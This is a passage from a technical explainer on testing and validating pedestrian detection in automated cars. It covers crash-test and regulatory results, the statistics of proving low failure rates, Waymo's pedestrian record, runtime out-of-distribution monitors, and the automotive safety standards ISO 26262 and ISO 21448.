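| Car | Crossing: day | Crossing: low beams | Crossing: high beams | Not crossing: day | Not crossing: low beams | Not crossing: high beams |
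|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 7 |
| 7 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| 8 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| 9 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 |

Car 4 never warned of a crossing pedestrian. Car 5 always did, but it often failed to warn of a pedestrian standing or walking ahead. A buyer could not have inferred either weakness from the other car's results. Car 9 was one of two cars that gave a warning in every run.

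Hsu used a statistical test to check whether each car responded the same way to crossing and non-crossing pedestrians. On low beams, car 8 passed because it never warned of either. Car 4 also passed, although it gave no warnings in seven runs with one type of pedestrian and four in seven with the other, because there were too few runs to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

A warning can also come too late to help. Hsu reports that when car 11, using low beams, warned of a crossing dummy, the average time to collision was 0.18 seconds for the walking dummy and 0.06 seconds for the running one. At 40 km/h, the car was then about 2 metres from the walking dummy and 0.7 metres from the running one.

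### The same dummy in different clothes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested whether clothing affects automatic braking at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024) describes the tests, in which three 2023 vehicle models drove at 40 km/h toward an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Average light on the crosswalk, controlled with light towers, was 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

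The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists how much each car slowed on average. The table shows the results for the Honda and the Mazda on low beams.

| Clothing | Honda, unlit | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, unlit | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 39% | 30% | 84% |
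| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | 0% | 62% | 38% | 32% |

Reflective strips help human drivers recognise a person's movement, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the test pedestrian wore them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection algorithms too brittle to handle how pedestrians' appearance varies at night. Road workers wear similar strips. SMIRK's anomaly detector also had trouble with a road worker, though in simulation and probably for a different reason.

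More light did not always help. With the dummy dressed in white, the Honda cut its speed by 95% at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux. A tester who had measured the car only at 0 and 20 lux could not have predicted the result at 10 lux.

The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the regular IIHS night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. That rating was correct for those clothes, but it was little help in predicting how the car would respond to reflective ones. Crash records point to a similar weakness on real roads. According to IIHS, pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make a negligible difference on dark roads.

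### Euro NCAP adds variations

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars, now varies its tests to check whether good results depend on one exact set-up. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) took effect in January 2026, and the programme revised it in July. Carmakers predict how their cars will perform, and laboratories run tests to check the predictions. According to MathWorks, a company that sells simulation software for these tests, four pedestrian scenarios run both by day and at night: an adult crossing from either side, an adult walking along the road, and a child stepping out from behind an obstruction.

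Euro NCAP calls the variations "robustness layers". Its *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sorts those for frontal collisions into speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstruction and glare. In one variation, the adult crosses from the near side at 8 km/h. Palao explains in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the new rating considers both how well the systems prevent crashes and how acceptable they are in everyday driving.

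Varying the test conditions is an improvement over a fixed test, because a car tuned to one speed and one empty track is likely to lose points. But the list of variations doesn't include clothing, so a car could do well on all five variations and still drive into someone wearing reflective strips. Carmakers also know the list in advance, so they could tune their cars to it.

### The US standard for pedestrian braking

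Unlike a rating, which rewards good performance, a US safety standard sets a legal minimum. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) created FMVSS 127, which will require new light vehicles to brake automatically for cars and pedestrians. In every pedestrian test, the car must avoid touching the dummy.

| What the dummy does | Light | Car's speed |
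|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right | Day, low beams, high beams | 10–60 km/h |
| Runs across from the left | Day | 10–60 km/h |
| Crosses from behind an obstruction | Day | 10–50 km/h |
| Stands in the road | Day, low beams, high beams | 10–55 km/h |
| Walks along the road | Day, low beams, high beams | 10–65 km/h |

The night tests matter because most pedestrians who die are hit in the dark (77% in 2019). The standard leaves a larger gap at high speeds, because it requires pedestrian braking only below 73 km/h and the tests stop at 65 km/h. Of the pedestrians killed by the front of a light vehicle in 2019, 47% died on roads with a posted limit of at least 45 mph (72 km/h).

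NHTSA tested six recent models in 2023, and only one avoided the dummy at every speed. Some others touched it at 10 km/h but avoided it at much higher speeds. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) warn that test planners often assume a system that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested violated this assumption or another common one, that a system which completes a manoeuvre would also complete it from any point along the way. Testing only at the top speed would therefore be unsafe.

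Carmakers object that a ban on any contact is impracticable and will cause more needless braking. The standard includes two tests for needless braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. These cover only a small sample of the harmless things a car passes in a day, so there is less evidence on false alarms than on misses.

The standard is not yet binding, and its deadline may be postponed. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the carmakers' association challenged the standard in court in January 2025 and that the court put the case on hold the next month. On 24 November 2026, the regulator proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In preliminary tests cited in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models struggled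 to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that a safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The 2029 deadline stands until the regulator adopts the change.

The US regulator also postponed the new pedestrian braking test in its separate rating programme by a year, to the 2027 model year, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

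### What five passes prove

The 2023 tests also included a stationary car as the target, usually with five runs at each speed. At 50 km/h, a BMW iX stopped in time in four runs and hit the target at 49.4 km/h in the other, so it had hardly braked. The collision came after the first three runs, so a three-run test would have missed it.

Even five passes out of five would prove little. If a car fails each run independently with probability p, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A car that fails 20% of the time would therefore pass five runs in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

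To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, testers set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 5, the solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than 45% of the time. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of passes needed to rule out a failure rate of p or more:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

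For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. The formula then simplifies to n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the "rule of three".

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The BMW's one failure in five runs leaves even more doubt, with a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of 0.5% to 72%. Car 9 in the earlier tests warned in all 55 of its runs. That would rule out a failure rate above 5.3% if every run had been the same kind of test, but the runs covered four scenarios and three kinds of light, and only six tested a non-crossing dummy under low beams.

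Track tests are therefore good at finding serious weaknesses but poor at showing that a system rarely fails. Failing five runs out of five, or detecting none of 19 crossing pedestrians, is strong evidence of a problem.

### From test runs to miles

The same reasoning applies to driving, with miles in place of runs. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). Setting this to 5% gives m ≈ 3/λ.

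*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. It found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

Pedestrian deaths alone require much more driving because they are rarer. NHTSA's early estimate for 2022 was 7,345, and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year. That is 0.23 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 1.3 billion miles without killing a pedestrian. The Governors Highway Safety Association's estimate of 7,148 deaths in 2024 raises the total to about 1.4 billion. (The national average includes motorways, where few people walk. A fair comparison for a city fleet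 would probably use a higher death rate, which would reduce the mileage.)

These totals also assume that no deaths occur. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Once a death occurs, the fleet has to drive further to support the same claim.

Measuring the death rate is even harder. With N deaths, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√N of the measured rate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the rates for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles for all deaths and around 42 billion for pedestrian deaths. Because this evidence would require so many miles and deaths, researchers turn to less severe crashes, which happen more often.

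### When the miles do not add up

The formula treats every mile as a new, independent trial of the same software in the same traffic. None of this is quite true.

Repeated trials often resemble one another. If a test team runs the same dummy past the same car five times, the five results may all depend on one feature of the scene. For groups of k similar trials with correlation ρ between their results, the effective number of trials is roughly

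n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If 100 runs are done in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide about as much information as 33 independent runs. Repeated passes by a taxi through the same crossing every hour are also correlated, because the pedestrians change but the street, the lamps and the parked cars stay much the same.

The software also changes. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets a new version every eight weeks, so each version covers 40 million miles. If no pedestrian is killed in those miles, they rule out only pedestrian death rates above 7.5 per 100 million miles, more than 30 times the rate for human drivers. Adding up the mileage of all versions assumes that no update made the detector worse.

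Developers can partly defend that assumption by running old recordings through the new version and checking that it still detects the same people. This works well for detection, because the recorded images don't depend on what the new software would have done. It works less well for the rest of the drive, because the recording can't show how a pedestrian would have reacted if the new version had braked earlier.

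Traffic changes too, most sharply when a company enters a new city. A hundred million miles driven in dry, sunny places provide good evidence about those places but almost none about pedestrians in snow. If 1% of the driving in the new city is in snow, the developer needs a separate result for that 1%.

### Rare events that keep appearing

More mileage should expose more weaknesses, which engineers can then fix. How much this helps depends on how the remaining dangers are distributed.

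Suppose there are 1,000 different situations that the software cannot handle, such as a person in an unusual costume or someone crawling after a dropped phone. If each occurs once in 100 million miles on average, the fleet will meet one of them about every 100,000 miles, which is fairly often.

Suppose that engineers permanently fix each kind as soon as the fleet first meets it. After 10 million miles, the fleet has met about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. The other 905 together still occur once every 110,000 miles, so the fixes have cut the rate by less than 10%. After 100 million miles, about 368 kinds remain, and the fleet still meets a new one every 270,000 miles.

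If there were only ten such situations, each occurring once in a million miles, their combined rate would be the same at the start, but after 10 million miles the fleet would almost certainly have met them all. A crash rate alone does not show which of the two cases applies.

A log of unusual encounters can. The Good–Turing estimate, which the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed, uses the kinds of event that have appeared exactly once:

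chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen once) / (all events recorded)

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters with pedestrians, and 300 of them were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is about 3%. Engineers can track whether this percentage falls as the log grows. They still have to decide what counts as a separate kind, and the log includes only encounters that a person noticed or a system detected.

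### Combining mileage with earlier evidence

Developers start with evidence from simulations, track tests and the record of earlier versions, and Bayesian methods let them combine it with mileage.

Suppose engineers consider two possibilities. The software is either "good", with 0.1 pedestrian deaths per 100 million miles, or "bad", with 1 per 100 million. On the earlier evidence, they think there is a 10% chance that it is bad. The fleet then drives 100 million miles without killing a pedestrian. Good software does this with probability e^(−0.1), or 90%, and bad software with probability e^(−1), or 37%. The updated chance that the software is bad is

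(0.10 × 0.37) / (0.10 × 0.37 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 4.3%

After 275 million miles without a death, the chance falls to 0.9%. A sceptic who started at 50% would be at 7.8% after the same mileage. The two results differ only because the sceptic trusts the earlier evidence less.

That trust is hard to justify for pedestrian recognition, because simulators include only the pedestrians that someone has modelled. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose a more cautious method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Engineers state only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with it. This keeps unstated optimism out of the result, but engineers still have to justify the 90% confidence.

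### Waymo's record with pedestrians

The robotaxi company Waymo has the largest published record of driverless mileage in the United States. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed its first 56.7 million driverless miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

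The confidence interval around such a figure is wide because the number of crashes is small. For example, if human drivers would have had 40 such crashes and the fleet had three, the reduction would be 92.5%. But the 95% interval for the fleet's expected number of crashes would run from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 78% to 98%. This is still a large improvement, and chance is unlikely to explain it.

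The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers and pedestrians, while robotaxi companies must report theirs to the regulator, so Waymo's researchers raised the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. A plausible change of benchmark would shrink the advantage without removing it. For example, if the right benchmark were half as high, a 92% reduction would become 84%.

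Two other objections are harder to answer. The company's own researchers wrote the study, though outsiders can check much of it because the company publishes its crash data. The study also counts injuries of any severity, whereas the public worries most about deaths. Koopman, who analysed the San Francisco crash, has repeatedly cautioned that a good record on minor crashes does not establish a low death rate. By September 2025, the fleet had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, about a tenth of the 1.3 billion calculated above. Even three times that distance would be far too little to show whether its rate of pedestrian deaths is low.

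### Investigations involving children

Federal investigators have looked at Waymo incidents that involved no collision and so would not have changed the company's crash rate. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported a series of similar cases. Waymo recalled its software in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

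On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It also said an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough with so many children nearby.

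If Waymo's account is right, the car did not miss the pedestrian. A car needs 8.6 metres to stop from 17 mph and 3.9 metres from 10 mph, assuming the same delay and braking as in the earlier stopping-distance examples. The regulator's question is therefore mainly about speed, and improving recall would not resolve it.

### What a low crash rate hides

A low rate of pedestrian injuries is the most direct evidence that a fleet has been safe on the streets where it drove. It reflects how the whole system performed, including with people and in situations that no test planner listed. It also puts an upper limit on how often misses can have caused harm, because if a detector regularly detected people in the car's path too late, the injuries would eventually appear in the data.

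But most misses don't end in a crash. The pedestrian may step back, another sensor may detect occupied space, or the car may already be slowing down for a traffic light. Suppose a detector misses one in 1,000 people about to enter the car's path, and something else prevents a collision in 99% of those misses. The fleet then hits one person in 100,000 such encounters. A second detector that misses one in 10,000 would produce the same crash rate if something else prevented only 90% of the collisions. The two fleets would look equally safe, but the first would depend much more on luck and other people's reactions. If it moved to a city with faster traffic or less cautious pedestrians, its crash rate could rise sharply without any change in its software.

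The random sample of fleet recordings described earlier can separate these cases if engineers also measure how long the software took to detect each person. Every encounter then provides data, not just the few that end in a crash. If one detection in 2,000 came too late for the car to stop, 100,000 encounters would include about 50 late detections, enough to estimate the rate to within about 28%. Public crash reports do not include detection delays, so outsiders can compare how often fleets injure pedestrians but not how often the software detects pedestrians too late.

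## Detecting inputs outside the validated domain while driving

No test programme can include every pedestrian a city car will encounter. But software called a runtime monitor might be able to detect when the car encounters something its tests did not cover, so that the car can slow down or stop. The monitor only has to detect that the perception function's output is less reliable than usual, without identifying what is unfamiliar.

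### Three events that call for an alarm

A vehicle can leave its operational design domain (ODD), meet an out-of-distribution input while still inside the ODD, or make an error on a familiar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) show these events as regions in a diagram of overlapping sets. The traffic-sign examples in the table come from Hodge and colleagues, and the pedestrian examples apply the same idea to the city shuttle described earlier.

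| Event | Traffic signs | Pedestrians | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the ODD | A Chinese sign, for a car built for Europe | Anyone on the street in rain above the 5 mm per hour limit | Rain sensor, map, clock |
| Out-of-distribution input inside the ODD | A rare sign that appears in few training images | A person in a carnival costume | How far the image differs from the training images |
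| Error on a familiar input | A sign that the network failed to learn | An ordinary adult whom the detector misses in daylight | The network's internal values, or a second sensor |

In the diagram by Dario and colleagues, the inputs that a network handles correctly only partly overlap with the familiar ones. The detector may well find the person in the costume, and it may miss the ordinary adult. A perfect test for unfamiliar inputs would therefore still raise some needless alarms and fail to flag some missed detections. Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" more broadly, to include gaps in what the network learned, so detection rates from different papers may not measure the same thing.

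Leaving the ODD is usually the easiest event to detect, because engineers can write its limits as rules. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, list such limits for a self-parking car, with heavy rain starting at 7.7 mm per hour. They combine the measured conditions with uncertainty about the network and its data to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly. They also refined the limits automatically from simulated drives. Someone should review rules refined this way, because one rule for heavy rain at higher speeds accepts visibility below about 2.6 km but rejects better visibility.

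### Confidence scores

The simplest signal is the detector's own confidence. This is useful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, and temperature scaling is a common correction. It divides the raw scores by a number T, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax formula converts them into shares. In the earlier example with raw scores of 2, 1 and −1, setting T = 2 lowers the pedestrian share from 71% to 55%. But T may not suit images unlike those used to choose it.

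Calibration also can't help when the detector produces no box for a person, because there is no score to correct. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether confidence reveals such misses in real driving. They ran a lidar detector on 6,019 frames from nuScenes and marked a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. They marked 15% of frames as errors.

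Each monitor's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random error frame as more suspicious than a random error-free one. A monitor that treated low confidence as suspicious scored 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is probably because error frames tend to contain more objects, and so at least one that the detector detects with very high confidence.

### Distance from the training data

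A second method compares the network's internal values, or features, with those from training:

1. Engineers run the training data through the network and store the features for each example.
2. While the car is driving, the monitor calculates the distance from the new features to the nearest stored examples.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Yatbaz and colleagues summarised each frame in 3,200 numbers and measured its average squared distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames. This method scored 0.617, only slightly better than guessing.

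The method helped even less on ordinary photographs of people. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested monitors that reject suspicious images and measured a detector's recall on the remaining ones. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. A distance-based monitor, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, raised recall only to 65.1%, because most of the missed people were in photographs that were not unusual.

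Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor learns from examples of the detector's failures. It compares the detector's features with those of a general-purpose vision network and treats a mismatch as a warning. It raised recall on the accepted images to 84.5%. The improvement was smaller on images with rain, snow or fog (from 66.1% to 71.4%) and on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches and tattoos (from 29.1% to 34.2% on average). The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its results contradict this. The monitor was therefore best at predicting failures like those it had learned from.

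### Reconstruction error and disagreement between models

SMIRK's input monitor, described earlier, uses reconstruction error, which is high when an autoencoder rebuilds an image poorly. The autoencoder works separately from the detector, so the monitor can reject an image that the detector handles well, as it did with the road worker.

Disagreement between models is more closely tied to the task. In a deep ensemble, engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting values and compare their answers. Suppose five copies steer by 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees. The average is 2 degrees and the standard deviation is 0.6. If they steer by −8, −1, 2, 5 and 12 degrees, the average is still 2, but the standard deviation is 6.6, so the monitor should raise an alarm. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that requires training only one network, which is run several times with random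 parts switched off.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested both methods in more than 70 simulated drives with over 250 failures. The networks only had to keep a car in its lane, and the failures came from conditions such as night and snow or from faults deliberately added to the networks. Ensembles predicted most failures several seconds ahead without false alarms and did better than an autoencoder.

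These results are far better than those from nuScenes, but the task was much easier. Snow changes the whole image, and a lane-keeping network that can't handle it produces visibly erratic outputs. A missed pedestrian, by contrast, may occupy a few hundred pixels of an otherwise ordinary scene, and all the networks in an ensemble may miss the pedestrian because they were trained on the same data.

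### Comparing sensors: the dependability cage

A "dependability cage" surrounds the driving software with monitors that check its behaviour. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe one that compares the object lists from a camera and a lidar:

1. It calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and other properties.
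2. It removes objects outside the zone from both lists, along with detections that are too old.
3. It looks for pairs of objects whose class, distance, width and height agree within set limits.
4. If an object in either list has no partner, it reports an inconsistency.

The researchers tested this on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three scenes. When only the lidar detected a wooden dummy inside the zone, the monitor reported the inconsistency as intended. But the monitor treats two empty lists as consistent, so it raises no alarm if both sensors miss a pedestrian. The freight-train design has the same weakness, because fog could affect every detection unit at once.

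In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) moved the idea to a full-size Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network assigned it no class, and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was reasonable because the box was a real obstacle. With only two networks, however, the monitor could not determine which was wrong. The full design includes a majority vote, which needs at least three networks.

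A separate anomaly monitor also stopped the car for a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the training data. After the team added recordings of this scene to the training data, the retrained network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. These were demonstrations, so they give no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Results from runway images

Runway detection is far more constrained than driving. In Dario and colleagues' study, every test image contained exactly one runway, and the ODD specified clear daylight and limited the aircraft's position and angles. The detector still erred on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images, under a strict rule requiring an intersection over union of 0.7. The team tested one monitor for each of the three events. All figures in the table are shares of the whole image set.

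| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD: aircraft position and angles | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution: brightness, saturation and similar properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together halved the remaining errors, to 10.5% of all images, but rejected 40.8% of the images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have left errors in 12.0% of images, only slightly more. The monitor of internal values was the most selective, with errors making up about 38% of the images it rejected. For the out-of-distribution monitor, the figure was 21%, almost the same as the share of errors in the whole set.

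The ranking reversed when the team corrupted the images. With medium noise, the detector was wrong on 60% of images, and the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image. The monitor of internal values caught errors on fewer than 4% of images, perhaps because the noise disturbed the values it relied on. The methods therefore complement each other, but Dario and colleagues concluded that such monitors still reject too many good results for safety-critical systems.

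### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that looks low for single images can be unusable in a car. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per frame would raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour.

Requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames would reduce this to about one every nine hours (108,000 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.1 per hour) if the frames were independent. But if each false alarm lasts ten frames because the same odd shadow stays in view, the 1,080 alarms form 108 episodes an hour, and all of them pass the three-frame rule. Requiring 11 consecutive frames would remove them but would also delay every real alarm by a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres.

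Measurements from real driving suggest that combining frames helps only a little. Yatbaz and colleagues trained a monitor on the detector's features, and using four frames instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the error frames, the four-frame version also flagged 76% of the error-free frames, compared with 82% for the single-frame version. Catching half of the error frames still meant flagging 24% of the error-free ones.

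### What the car does after an alarm

Most of these monitors report only that something may be wrong in the scene. The one tested by Yatbaz and colleagues does not indicate where the missed road user is, so the planning software cannot steer around the road user and can only make the car drive more cautiously.

Slowing down is often the least disruptive way to reduce risk, because a car can stop from 30 km/h in less than half the distance it needs from 50 km/h. Developers could therefore have the car slow down for a weak alarm and stop only for a strong one. False alarms would then disrupt driving less, although a car that slowed down for four out of five frames would drive slowly nearly all the time.

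The 2026 dependability cage has several levels of response. If one network's output conflicts with the others', the system excludes that network. If the scene looks unfamiliar, the system switches to simpler software without machine learning, which groups lidar points and classifies them by shape, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car can then continue with restrictions or stop. If the car cannot resolve the problem, a remote operator can change its settings, stop it or drive it. The team has not yet validated the switch to the simpler software, which would also need its own tests with people whose shapes do not resemble upright cylinders.

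### Whether the monitor can be validated

The main objection is that most monitors are learned functions, tested on kinds of unfamiliar data that someone had already identified. Hodge and colleagues warn that such monitors may perform well on the unfamiliar data used in development but poorly on other unfamiliar data. Validating the monitor therefore raises the same open-context problem as validating the perception system.

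Some monitors also add little even on known data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* compared several monitors on street images with one that raised alarms at random. The random monitor caught errors in 20% of images, and two standard classifiers caught them in 18% and 19%. The paper's own monitor rarely rejected a good result, but it caught none of the dangerous cases where perception missed a stopped car ahead.

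Defenders of monitors can reply that a monitor only needs to reduce the risk that remains after other measures, so it can miss some errors. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor catches half of those misses in time, the combined miss rate falls to one in 2,000. This is a good reason to install a monitor, as long as its false alarms do not cause more harm than it prevents.

It is a weaker reason to expect a particular reduction. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misses in the snow and fog its developers tested, but only 10% of other misses. If snow and fog account for a fifth of the misses on the road, the monitor catches 26% of all misses (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%).

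Developers can estimate the overall figure from the random sample of fleet recordings described earlier, which includes situations that nobody listed. In that example, people found 20 missed pedestrians in 10,000 encounters. If the monitor had raised an alarm in time for 12 of them, its measured success rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. A cautious developer would claim only 36% in the safety case. Developers would have to repeat the measurement after retraining the detector.

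## How technical safety standards treat an open environment

Technical standards describe what evidence developers should collect from tests and monitors, and how to use it to argue that a vehicle is safe. Five are directly relevant to learned perception in road vehicles, and they differ in how much they expect engineers to know about a function's inputs and outputs.

| Standard | Subject | Inputs | Outputs |
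|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Fall within specified conditions | Have a full specification, and any deviation is a malfunction |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | Include situations nobody has thought of | Have a specification that may be incomplete |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Belong to an input space that developers define and refine | Will sometimes be wrong, within limits that developers justify |
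| UL 4600 | Vehicles without human supervision | Include whatever the vehicle may meet | Must be safe enough by criteria that developers defend |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Complete automated driving systems | Depend on the operating conditions and on stated assumptions | Must meet risk criteria that developers choose |

### ISO 26262: faults in a system that engineers can specify

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a broken wire or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone (severity), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (exposure), and how easily the driver or others could prevent that harm (controllability). Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below ASIL A are labeled QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is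 enough.

Suppose a fault stops a city car from braking for pedestrians, and engineers rate the hazard highest for severity and exposure. The rating table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* makes it ASIL B if a driver can easily control it and ASIL D if nobody can. Removing the driver therefore makes the requirements much stricter.

Engineers split each safety requirement into smaller ones, write software for each, and verify every piece against its specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined where machine learning disrupts this process. Engineers can still trace a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to the hazard behind it, and they can specify what data to collect. But the training set replaces a detailed specification, and a training set is always incomplete.

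Salay and colleagues also checked the standard's software development techniques. Of the 75 techniques, 34 apply to individual software units, and about 40% of those make no sense for a trained model, such as the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose. Some techniques work unchanged, such as deliberately breaking connections in a network to see what happens, while others, such as code walkthroughs, need adapting. The highly recommended techniques that work unchanged are mostly for the lower integrity levels, so developers of the highest-risk functions get the least help.

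Salay and colleagues recommended dropping the requirement for complete specifications of functions such as perception, but keeping partial ones. For example, software could reject any "pedestrian" more than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall. This rule would prevent some false alarms, but it could also reject a real person on stilts. They also suggested using several pedestrian recognisers with different training data and treating disagreement between them as a warning. They advised against end-to-end driving networks because retraining can change any internal structure that assessors have identified.

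The analysis used the 2011 first edition of ISO 26262. The 2018 second edition did not close the gap, and ISO/PAS 8800 now has an annex on where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning.

### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cases where this is not true. The specification may be incomplete, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign, or performance may be inadequate, for example if a sensor's range is too short. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, even though nothing in the car is broken.

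The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, depending on whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | An adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Someone pushes a wardrobe across the road on a trolley; nobody has tested this, but the car would stop |
| **Hazardous** | Tests show that the car detects people in dark coats too late at dusk | The car would miss someone crawling after a dropped phone, but nobody has tested this |

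Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. For known hazards, they improve the function or restrict its use, then test again. To find unknown hazards, they use methods such as long drives on public roads and randomly varied simulations. If a test drive reveals the problem with the crawling person, that scenario becomes a known hazard. If engineers then retrain the detector and new tests show that the car stops, the scenario is still known but no longer hazardous.

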